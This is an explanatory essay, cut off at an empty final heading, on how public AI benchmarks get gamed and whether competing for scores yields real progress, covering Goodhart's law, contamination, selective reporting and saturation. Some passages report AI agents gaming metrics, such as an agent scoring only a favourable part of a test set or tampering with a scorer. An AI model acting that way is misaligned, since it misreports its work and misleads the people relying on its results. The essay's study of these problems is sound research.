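# Gaming of public AI benchmarks, and whether it leads to real research progress

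## What public benchmarks are and what counts as gaming them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, served as a benchmark for image recognition through the 2010s, and MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, later did the same for language models. Developers quote their scores in papers and in presentations to shareholders. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, so developers have reason to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. The easiest way does not always improve the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. Gaming a benchmark means raising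 a score without a matching improvement in that ability, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

### How a benchmark works

Machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt calls the design of benchmarks "one simple trick" in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The trick is to split a body of data in two. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, from which a model learns. The test set, or holdout, is only for scoring: the model attempts tasks it has not met before, the scoring rule counts the correct answers, and the leaderboard ranks the results. Hardt says benchmarks of this kind appeared in the late 1950s, declined in the 1970s and spread in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they grew from a tool for deciding what research to fund into the field's "iron rule", under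 which a new method is justified largely by beating the best existing score.

A test score, like an opinion poll result, is an estimate from a sample. Researchers want to know how a model would do on a random future example, and *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, presents the held-out test set as a way to estimate this by statistical sampling. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test contains n random tasks, the score equals p on average, and its standard error (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions and about a third of a point on a test as long as MMLU.

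The formula holds only if a model's makers chose it without learning anything from the test set. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* how competition breaks this condition. A team submits a model, sees the score, builds on the change if the score went up and tries something else if it went down. Some of the changes that raise the score are real improvements, while others happen to suit the particular questions in the test, and nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone. After many rounds, the score may keep rising while accuracy on new tasks stays the same. This is called adaptive overfitting, which means fitting a system to the chance features of one test set by using its past scores to choose the next submission, and a team can do it without ever seeing a test question.

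Actual practice is even less strict. In the Max Planck Institute essay, Hardt remarks that statisticians would lock the test set in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Language models are now trained on huge crawls of the internet, and outsiders seldom know what a given crawl contained. Some organisers therefore keep tasks semi-private, exposing them only to the systems being tested, or private, exposing them to almost no one. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, memory, tools and retries. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) complain in *Benchmark Contamination* that leaderboards publish only the model and the score. They compare the reader to an examiner with two students who both scored 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by reading the answer key beforehand.

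### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general worry is known in economics as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000) explains that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so a regularity among the old ones stops holding once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about the audit of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern was thinking of examinations, where a good degree becomes less informative about a student the more everyone expects the student to get one.

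*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Each involves a goal and a metric that stands in for it. For a benchmark, the goal is the ability it is meant to measure, and the metric is the score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model, each truly 80% accurate, on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the original law does not seem to concern this effect and that including it makes the term very broad. That objection to the term is fair, but the effect still matters for leaderboards,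 because the top entry is always selected for its high score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a metric reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Answer keys, for example, contain mistakes. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) includes label errors among the recurring concerns it collected from 257 papers. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that climbs from 60% to 80% has almost certainly learned something. But a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and it can score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

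Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests. There is a close parallel in language models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models and found that those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU for the same amount of training computation. On two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when each model's answer was the completion it rated most likely. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, listing all four options, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. They had probably become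 better at multiple choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates a similar problem with automated judges. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that learns to grade answers may come to reward length, and selecting answers by its grades then yields longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The benchmark's maker wants to know which model is best, while the developer wants to come first. Gordienko and colleagues treat this as election fraud, in which each task is a voter, each model is a candidate, and training on a task's data is a bribe. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models on the leaderboard, the median model would need training on 13 tasks to reach first place if the leaderboard averages scores, and on 22 if it ranks models by how often they beat each other. These counts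 assume that training on a task puts the model at the top of that task.

### When a higher score is an improvement

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure but leaves open whether the underlying ability also rose. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally distinguishes improvement from gaming when people adapt to a decision rule. For example, suppose a software company screens job applicants with a program that counts contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. They have improved if contributing builds skill, but they have gamed the rule if skilled people merely happen to contribute more. The paper defines improvement as the average true quality after people adapt minus the average before. A rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise. The same act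 can therefore be improvement or gaming, depending on whether it raises true quality, which the person who wrote the rule may not know.

In one of their examples, the rule uses only a by-product of quality, which cannot itself make anyone better. People still improve under this rule if raising the by-product together with a real cause of quality takes less effort than faking the by-product alone. A benchmark score is such a by-product, so competition for it can raise ability, but only where building a better model takes less effort than using a trick to gain points. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) adds that a decision-maker who does not know which features matter can find out by watching what happens when people change them strategically.

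### From hill-climbing to exploiting the scorer

The practices that raise benchmark scores range from ordinary to plainly dishonest. Hill-climbing, in which a developer makes successive changes to a system and keeps each one that raises a chosen score, is everyday work. It is a textbook method when done on data held out from training, but doing it on a public test set gradually makes the system less independent of the test data, and the statistics require that independence. This happens even though nobody hides anything.

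A developer can go further by testing many variants and publishing only the best result, which is called selective reporting. Each score may be honestly obtained, but readers cannot correct for luck because they do not know how many variants were tested. This practice is central to the dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles the test without containing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list several forms. Some developers mix question-and-answer data into the early stage of training, when a model otherwise learns from general text. Others choose their whole mixture of training data by checking which one leads to the best benchmark scores, so the benchmarks shape the model even though no one wrote practice questions for them.

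Contamination usually means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers. A developer can cause it deliberately, or it can happen by accident when a web crawl collects a published test. Angulo and colleagues broaden the term to cover any way a model gets information about the answers other than through the ability being tested. Their examples include the documents used to write the questions, later news that reveals the outcome of a forecasting question, heavy exposure to the template behind a question, and answers the model looks up during the test. They argue that a private test set prevents only the questions themselves from leaking.

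The most extreme form of gaming is exploiting the scorer. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination, in which the model has gained information about the answer. In exploitation, the scorer gives credit to an answer that does not deserve it, for instance because a program has tampered with the check meant to grade it.

The practices on this scale that distort results most are not always the ones people consider most wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found evidence that training on the test task may affect benchmark results more than contamination does, although far fewer people would call it wrong. Severe gaming can also occur without anyone being to blame. *Automating ML for Science*, a 2026 study of AI agents that hill-climb on scientific problems, gave an agent the papers, code and data behind 12 published tasks and told it to improve the reported metric. The study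 found severe gaming in 5 of the 12, such as scoring only a favourable part of the test set or using test data to choose between models. It attributed much of this to the materials, which often lacked a clear metric or a fixed split of the data.

### The dispute over the word

People define "gaming" differently. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses it for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but still give an unintended advantage, such as parents buying an attic full of unread books because a school's admissions model counts the books at home. Gordienko and colleagues apply it to any strategic action aimed at a better rank, including deliberate training on test data. The word "benchmaxxing" has become popular among practitioners. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* uses it for both outright cheating and training on data that resembles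 the test data, which the article considers "not necessarily cheating" but misleading about what the model can do.

Training on the test task divides opinion most sharply. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say it "is not a malpractice" and ask why developers should ignore what they know about the tasks ahead. Angulo and colleagues count some of the same behaviour as contamination, specifically when a model has learned a type of problem so well that it answers without the reasoning the problem was meant to require. Much of this disagreement is about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Practice at multiple choice inflates an MMLU score if the test is meant to measure knowledge, but counts as learning if the test is meant to measure skill at answering exam questions. To check a given case, Angulo and colleagues propose choosing, before scoring, changes that shouldn't affect someone who has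 the ability, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant clause, and then reporting the score with and without them. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on the familiar pattern of the problem.

The word "gaming" also implies a moral judgment. Miller and colleagues observe that people usually call an adaptation good or bad from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. This is one reason to define gaming by how score and ability change, and to treat motive separately.

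### Three meanings of progress

Defenders and critics of benchmarks also mean different things by "real research progress". Sometimes they mean models that are better at the work people want from them, including work that no benchmark covers. Sometimes they mean methods that work elsewhere, such as a network design or training procedure that one team found while trying to raise a score and that helps other teams on other data. The technical term for this is external validity, which means how far a result on one test holds on other data or in real use. Sometimes they mean a better understanding of why a model succeeds or fails.

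Better models, new methods and scientific understanding don't always arrive together. A company can build a better model by buying more computing power, without any new method. Engineers can use a method successfully for years before anyone explains why it works. Researchers learn something from an experiment in which models fail after the names in a word problem are changed, even though the experiment improves no model. Critics in the literature that Dhar and colleagues reviewed focus on understanding. They argue that a field that puts benchmark gains first can produce ever stronger results while explaining little about what its models learn.

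Gaming can distort both the absolute scores and the ranking on a leaderboard. If every developer inflates its score by five points, the scores are wrong but the ranking stays the same. If only one does, the ranking may be wrong too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur. For benchmarks, it is an empirical question whether effort aimed at the score produces better models, methods that work elsewhere or better understanding, and how much it reduces the score's value as a measure.

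## The case that competing for scores drives progress

Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual complaints, including gaming, narrow research goals and results that don't carry over to the real world, and concedes, "All of this is true." But he argues that climbing leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, though fixable.

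Hardt admits that he made this observation in hindsight. Computing power and data also grew enormously over the same years, and either might account for the progress. Defenders therefore need to explain how competing for scores could produce better methods even when the scores are unreliable.

### Why the order can survive when the level is wrong

Hardt starts by distinguishing a model's absolute score from its rank among other models. Accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but rankings replicate "to a surprising degree". Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. A researcher choosing between two network designs only needs to know which is better.

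For years, developers tested designs with little compute on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet. Researchers later confirmed that popular models rank in largely the same order on both. Hardt's group also built ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but its size and number of classes. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the leading designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet.

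The group also proved that mistakes in the answer key don't necessarily change a ranking. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions and a random 10% of the answers in its key are wrong. A model with true accuracy p gets credit for 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so its score is 0.9p + 0.1(1−p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. A model with 80% accuracy scores 74%, and one with 90% accuracy scores 82%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better model still ranks first. This works only if the key's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, which is no longer the case if a model has learned the faulty key.

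### The common task method

Competitive testing of this kind owes much to a funding crisis in speech and language research. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech-recognition pioneer, describes how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded American funders in the 1960s that the work was premature. Pierce called it "an experience, not an experiment", complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them.

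Jelinek's group at IBM, which he joined in 1972, ran experiments that compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a measure that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech-recognition programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, and extended the comparison from algorithms to rival research groups. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

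In what became known as the common task method, organisers define a task and hand out the data, so a newcomer doesn't have to collect recordings or argue about what counts as success. Competitors may use any method they like, without first persuading anyone that it should work. This freedom helped unfashionable ideas. Quanta Magazine recounts that on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI of the day failed to beat supposedly "dumb" statistical approaches. Because scoring is automatic, comparing two methods takes little effort, and when a group shares how it won, the others can build on its method.

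Easy comparison matters most for small gains, which people would not notice by looking at a system's output. If thirty successive changes each remove 5% of the remaining errors, about a fifth of the original errors are left. According to Liberman, this is roughly how speech recognition and machine translation became usable, through a very large number of small improvements over several decades, without any major breakthrough. The steady gains also helped DARPA justify its funding through years when there was no successful product. Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first and said the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

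Liberman also thinks that engineering may lead to scientific understanding, because algorithms developed for competitions now let linguists find patterns in huge collections of speech and text. Pierce had assumed the opposite, that engineers must wait for the science of language to mature. Liberman compares the algorithms to the microscope and the telescope. Such tools make understanding possible, but linguists still have to do the research.

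### Frictionless reproducibility

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of recent AI progress to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and setting public challenges with a leaderboard. Where all three are routine, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and begin changing it. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

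Donoho argues for shared data, shared code and public challenges by describing research that lacks one of them. With data and code but no challenge, researchers have no agreed task or single measure to focus on. With data and a challenge but no shared code, as in the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, competitors can see who is ahead but cannot build on the leader's work. Much clinical research has no common dataset because patient records are confidential. Donoho therefore thinks competing for scores speeds up research only alongside shared data and code. He warns that people who take these for granted may come to think "it's all challenges" and neglect the rest.

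Donoho even argues that deep learning was replaceable. The boom began when AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. He says that other designs could have delivered the same improvement, and that one of them would then have attracted the attention and investment. Nobody can test this claim. He also says that any family of methods would have improved if industry had put the same billions into it. If so, money may have caused much of the progress that he credits to open competition.

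Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher who shares Donoho's view of the mechanism, puts more weight on the contest. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht (2026) says the ImageNet challenge "is why we use neural networks today instead of other methods", though he jokes about giving a single cause. He praises the field for being honest about how far "ruthless competition" drives its researchers. A year earlier, in *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he complained that many people around machine learning would rather develop more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well. The mechanism is plausible and fits the history, but few have studied it directly.

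### Why tricks might die out

Copying would do harm if researchers copied tricks as readily as real improvements, but defenders argue that later research eliminates the tricks. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, discussing Hardt's book on benchmarks in 2026, argued that people try a method that did well on a benchmark, find that it doesn't work on other or newer ones, and stop using it. Methods that exploit one test therefore tend not to survive, regardless of what was published about them. Donoho similarly says that a winning method may be "just a set of random tweaks with no rhyme or reason" that came first through noise. He relies on review by the research community, rather than the competition itself, to pick out the advances that matter.

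An invented example shows how strong such a filter could be. Suppose that of 100 methods that topped a leaderboard, 50 are real improvements and 50 are tricks. Other teams try them all on new data, where a real improvement helps 80% of the time and a trick 20% of the time, and they drop whatever doesn't help. On average, 40 real improvements and 10 tricks remain. After a second trial on different data, 32 real improvements and 2 tricks are left. Only half of the methods that topped the leaderboard were real improvements, but 94% of those still in use are. The trials also eliminated 18 real improvements, a loss that nobody would notice by looking only at the methods still in use.

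The calculation depends on the trials being independent. If every team tests the method on the same benchmark, or on a close relative of it, a trick that passed once will keep passing. Someone must also be willing to test a rival's method and drop it when it fails. Until that happens, the inflated score stays on the leaderboard and may mislead readers. So the filter can remove bad methods in the long run, but it doesn't make the current ranking more trustworthy.

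The filter argument also requires adoption to depend on whether a method works, but adoption often depends on other things. Donoho himself gives an example from biology. Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, spread so fast that a colleague told him no one would take his data seriously unless he presented it with Seurat. After studying the competing tools, he concluded that Seurat had spread because it was easy to use and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". Seurat may well be good software, but if convenience can spread a method through a whole field, wide use is weaker evidence of merit than the filter argument requires.

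### When the methods are secret

The filter also works only if outsiders can try the methods. Donoho observed in 2023 that the largest AI laboratories, except Meta, often shared neither data nor models, so others could not reproduce their work. He expected this to be temporary because researchers working in the open would catch up. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, solves only part of the problem. Recht points out that not knowing what such a model was trained on limits what someone who adapts it can learn from the results.

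For language models, secrecy also makes rankings less reliable, and Hardt considers the ranking the most dependable part of a benchmark. Developers in the ImageNet contests trained their models on the same photographs, so a higher rank pointed to a better design. Now a worse model that ranks higher "may have simply crammed better for the test", as the Max Planck Institute essay says. Hardt adds that rankings which combine many tasks are less stable than the old ones, and that adding a weak model to the list can change the order of the leaders. His best evidence that competing for scores drives progress therefore comes from a period whose conditions no longer hold for the most prominent models.

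Customers may provide a substitute filter. Recht expects that "the future of generative AI will be evaluated with our wallets" and that no leaderboard will help. He cites Meta, which he says tore up its AI division after a flop with users and a cheating scandal over its evaluations. Customers' choices may remove a bad model from the market, but they do much less to spread good methods, because neither customers nor competitors learn how a company built the model that customers prefer. Progress can continue inside each company, but copying between groups, which Liberman and Donoho describe as fast, becomes slower and less certain.

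### Large differences and small ones

People who build benchmarks defend them on more modest grounds. Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research group that makes and runs AI benchmarks. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, he responded to the common complaint that benchmarks soon saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. "A saturated benchmark is not a problem," he said. He argued that even a test that models have already mastered on the day of its release is useful, because it ties a vague impression of progress to a definite set of tasks. He also thinks carefully made benchmarks last. GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked, appeared at the end of 2023, and he estimates that it took about two years to saturate.

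Statistics supports part of this defence. If one model scores 60% and another 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the gap is about ten times what chance alone would typically produce. A few mistakes in the answer key, or five points of inflation, won't reverse the ranking. Burnham gave the example of an even cruder measure, the Remote Labor Index, in which human graders judge whether a customer would accept an AI's work on real freelance jobs. That was good enough at the time because the failures were obvious. One system, asked to draw the Superman logo, handed in an unrecognisable blob. He expects finer judgments to be harder. But developers at the top of a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart, so answer-key mistakes or inflated scores can decide who comes first.

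According to Burnham, a model that does well on GPQA can, "short of abject cheating", answer similar self-contained science questions, but readers shouldn't expect the test to show how much the model will help a working scientist. Adamczewski was less satisfied. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would be answering such questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed. He suspects that long, messy, real work is inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

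### Evidence from open mathematics

Benchmarks can avoid this difficulty by testing models on problems that people already want solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved questions in mathematics whose solutions a program can check. Burnham argues that a solution to any one of them is valuable in itself because some mathematician wants the answer, so nobody has to generalise from the test to real use.

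AI has since produced such answers outside any leaderboard. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

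Gaming cannot explain these results. Neither solution existed beforehand, so neither could have leaked into the training data, and the developer's motives don't affect whether a proof is correct. Companies may still announce successes and omit the problems their models failed to solve. That would distort estimates of how often the models succeed, but it wouldn't change the fact that they solved these two problems. The results are therefore evidence against the view that rising scores are only inflation.

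These mathematical results are much weaker evidence about what caused the gains. More computing power, better training data and new methods could all have raised mathematical ability even without competition for public rank. A company can also train a model on problems with checkable answers and work to raise its scores on private tests. Crediting the public contest would require comparing similar research efforts with and without it, or tracing a particular method from a leaderboard to a result like these.

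## The case that gaming corrupts measurement and misdirects research

Few critics of benchmarks deny that AI models have improved. They complain that competition makes scores less meaningful, that researchers neglect whatever is not scored, and that the groups with the most money and computing power gain the most. These complaints are only partly about gaming, since even entirely honest competitors could narrow the field's research if they all worked on the same few tests.

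### A finite test and a general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) say they think researchers are mistaken when they present a benchmark as a measure of general vision or general language understanding. They compare this mistake to that of a museum in a children's book, the source of their title, which supposedly contains everything in the world. Grover, a Sesame Street puppet, walks through places such as the Carrot Room, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

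Their argument concerns construct validity, which means how well a test represents the ability that people say it measures. For a narrow task such as transcribing telephone calls, anyone can check this, because a random sample of calls makes a fair test. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample from it. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of how a model handles the kinds of questions already included, but no information about the kinds left out.

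Convenience often decided what went into a benchmark. GLUE, a well-known set of English language tasks, started with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of its developers' colleagues. The developers narrowed these down largely by whether the licence allowed use, the format was manageable and models still had room to improve. ImageNet took its categories from a database of English words developed in another field. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

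Raji and colleagues also argue that a popular test steers research toward the methods that suit it. In the 1960s, AI researchers focused on chess and neglected other problems. Searching many moves ahead won games, so they also neglected other approaches. Raji and colleagues call chasing the best score "a very peculiar way of doing science" because researchers make small changes and report higher numbers instead of testing hypotheses. The paper cites Lorenza Saitta, who complained in 1995 that the practice let people publish "dull papers" about minor variations on existing methods. Small improvements can add up, as they did in speech recognition, but even a long series of them may never explain why the methods worked.

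Averaging scores across tasks also ignores how much accuracy each task needs. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs at least 99%. A leaderboard that averages the two scores counts a point gained on either task equally.

The museum argument shows that no finite test can prove a general ability, but a finite test can still be good evidence of one. Models that do well on one test may also do well on others, as image-recognition designs did on ImageNet and ImageNot. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks. For broader claims they recommend other methods, such as analysing a model's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

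### Which scores developers show

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which tests to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, read the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025 and recorded every benchmark they mentioned. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

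Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Other announcements listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point labeled it "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices".

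With so many tests available, two equally good models can each come first on the tests their own developers choose to show. This is selective reporting of tests instead of model variants. However, Baack and colleagues did not check whether the omitted scores were worse. Their data also include models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests, and exclude the longer technical documents where developers often publish more results.

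They also concluded that criticism did little to slow the use of a popular benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the test came after that report. But the test was new in 2025 and its use was still growing, so later mentions would probably have outnumbered earlier ones anyway. The criticism didn't stop developers from using the test, but the 60% figure doesn't show whether it put some of them off.

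Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably argue that some narrowing is acceptable for the sake of comparability where researchers share tests. Product announcements seem to provide less comparability than this argument assumes, while some of the narrowing remains. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics, at least in part.

Coding benchmarks are narrow in another way. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a study of how well AI agents design software specifications, surveyed 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. The developers reported results on 26 public coding benchmarks. In 24 of these, each task states in advance what the program must do, and the scorer checks whether it does so. According to their public documentation, none of the 26 tests whether an AI agent can judge if the requested behaviour makes sense, although software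 engineers often have to do this. The survey covers only what developers report publicly, and they may work on this skill and measure it privately.

### When a test stops separating the best models

Even a valid test becomes less useful for ranking models once it saturates. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this has happened by comparing the best and fifth-best scores on 60 text-only benchmarks. They collected the benchmarks using 61 documents from major developers and widely cited research papers.

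Their measure divides the gap between those two scores by the gap's standard error. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 if the scores are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows beyond what chance would explain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth best scores 86%. By the ordinary formula, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points and the index is below 0.001, so the test separates the models well. Under their rule, the test counts as if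 it had 32 questions, which raises the standard error to about 8 points and the index to 0.79, or high saturation.

The researchers tested this choice by switching to the full number of questions. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating what share of them is saturated.

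Two of its other findings are also tentative. Saturation rose with age, from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Private test sets appeared to offer no protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when the best models saturate a valid test, scoring near its ceiling, they may simply have mastered the task. Researchers can then write a harder test, and they often do. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 had appeared within the previous three years. Even so, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from early 2026 that still reported results on MMLU, which dates from 2020, or on a variant of it. Replacing a test also has a drawback, since scores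 on the new test can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone runs the older models again.

### How benchmarking took over AI research

Misleading scores do more harm when researchers use them to decide what to work on. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks came to determine much of the direction of AI research. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched archives. They also analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, using keywords to estimate how quickly researchers were publishing on each of five approaches to AI.

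Koch and Peterson write that before the late 1980s, AI researchers pursued rival theories of intelligence and had no agreed way to settle their disagreements. DARPA gave large grants to a small group of scientists. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and according to a history they quote, relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations. Public promises far exceeded results, and funding collapsed. The common task method then gave funders a number they could check.

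For about 25 years, the field valued accuracy most, but not exclusively. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the amount of training data, so a method that learned from few examples could stand out. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each fashionable at times. Limited data and computing power kept them roughly competitive.

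That changed after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its design closely resembled a neural network from 1989, but it had about 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics processors. Other methods could not use large datasets and graphics processors as well. From 2013, publications on neural networks rose steeply while those on other methods stayed flat.

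Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning a field organised around a single approach and a single measure of success. When publication depends on having the best score, a researcher's safest choice is to improve the current leading model slightly. Companies had a similar reason to keep enlarging their networks. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computation, "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that large networks are hard to interpret. Reviewers could therefore judge them by little except accuracy, which made benchmarks even more important.

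The authors nevertheless credit benchmarks with making the deep learning revolution possible. They think AI made its most dramatic progress largely because outsiders set its goals, but that researchers therefore gave less attention to methods that people can understand or that need less data and electricity. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It effectively solved the prediction task in a contest among biologists, but it didn't bring them any closer to understanding how proteins fold.

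Koch and Peterson expect other sciences to follow AI's example. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains of science, while two older statistical methods, linear and logistic regression, have stagnated or fallen behind. This is consistent with their forecast but doesn't show whether benchmarks contributed to the shift.

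Koch and Peterson's evidence that the field narrowed is stronger than their evidence that benchmarks were to blame. Several approaches coexisted for 25 years under benchmarking, and the field narrowed only when cheap parallel hardware and very large datasets became available. Keyword counts can't separate the effects of benchmarking, hardware and data. The number of papers on the other approaches held roughly steady while the field grew, although *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that relies on Koch and Peterson's account, describes those approaches as having "rapidly faded away". Koch and Peterson themselves say it is "unanswerable" whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge.

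### Who gains most

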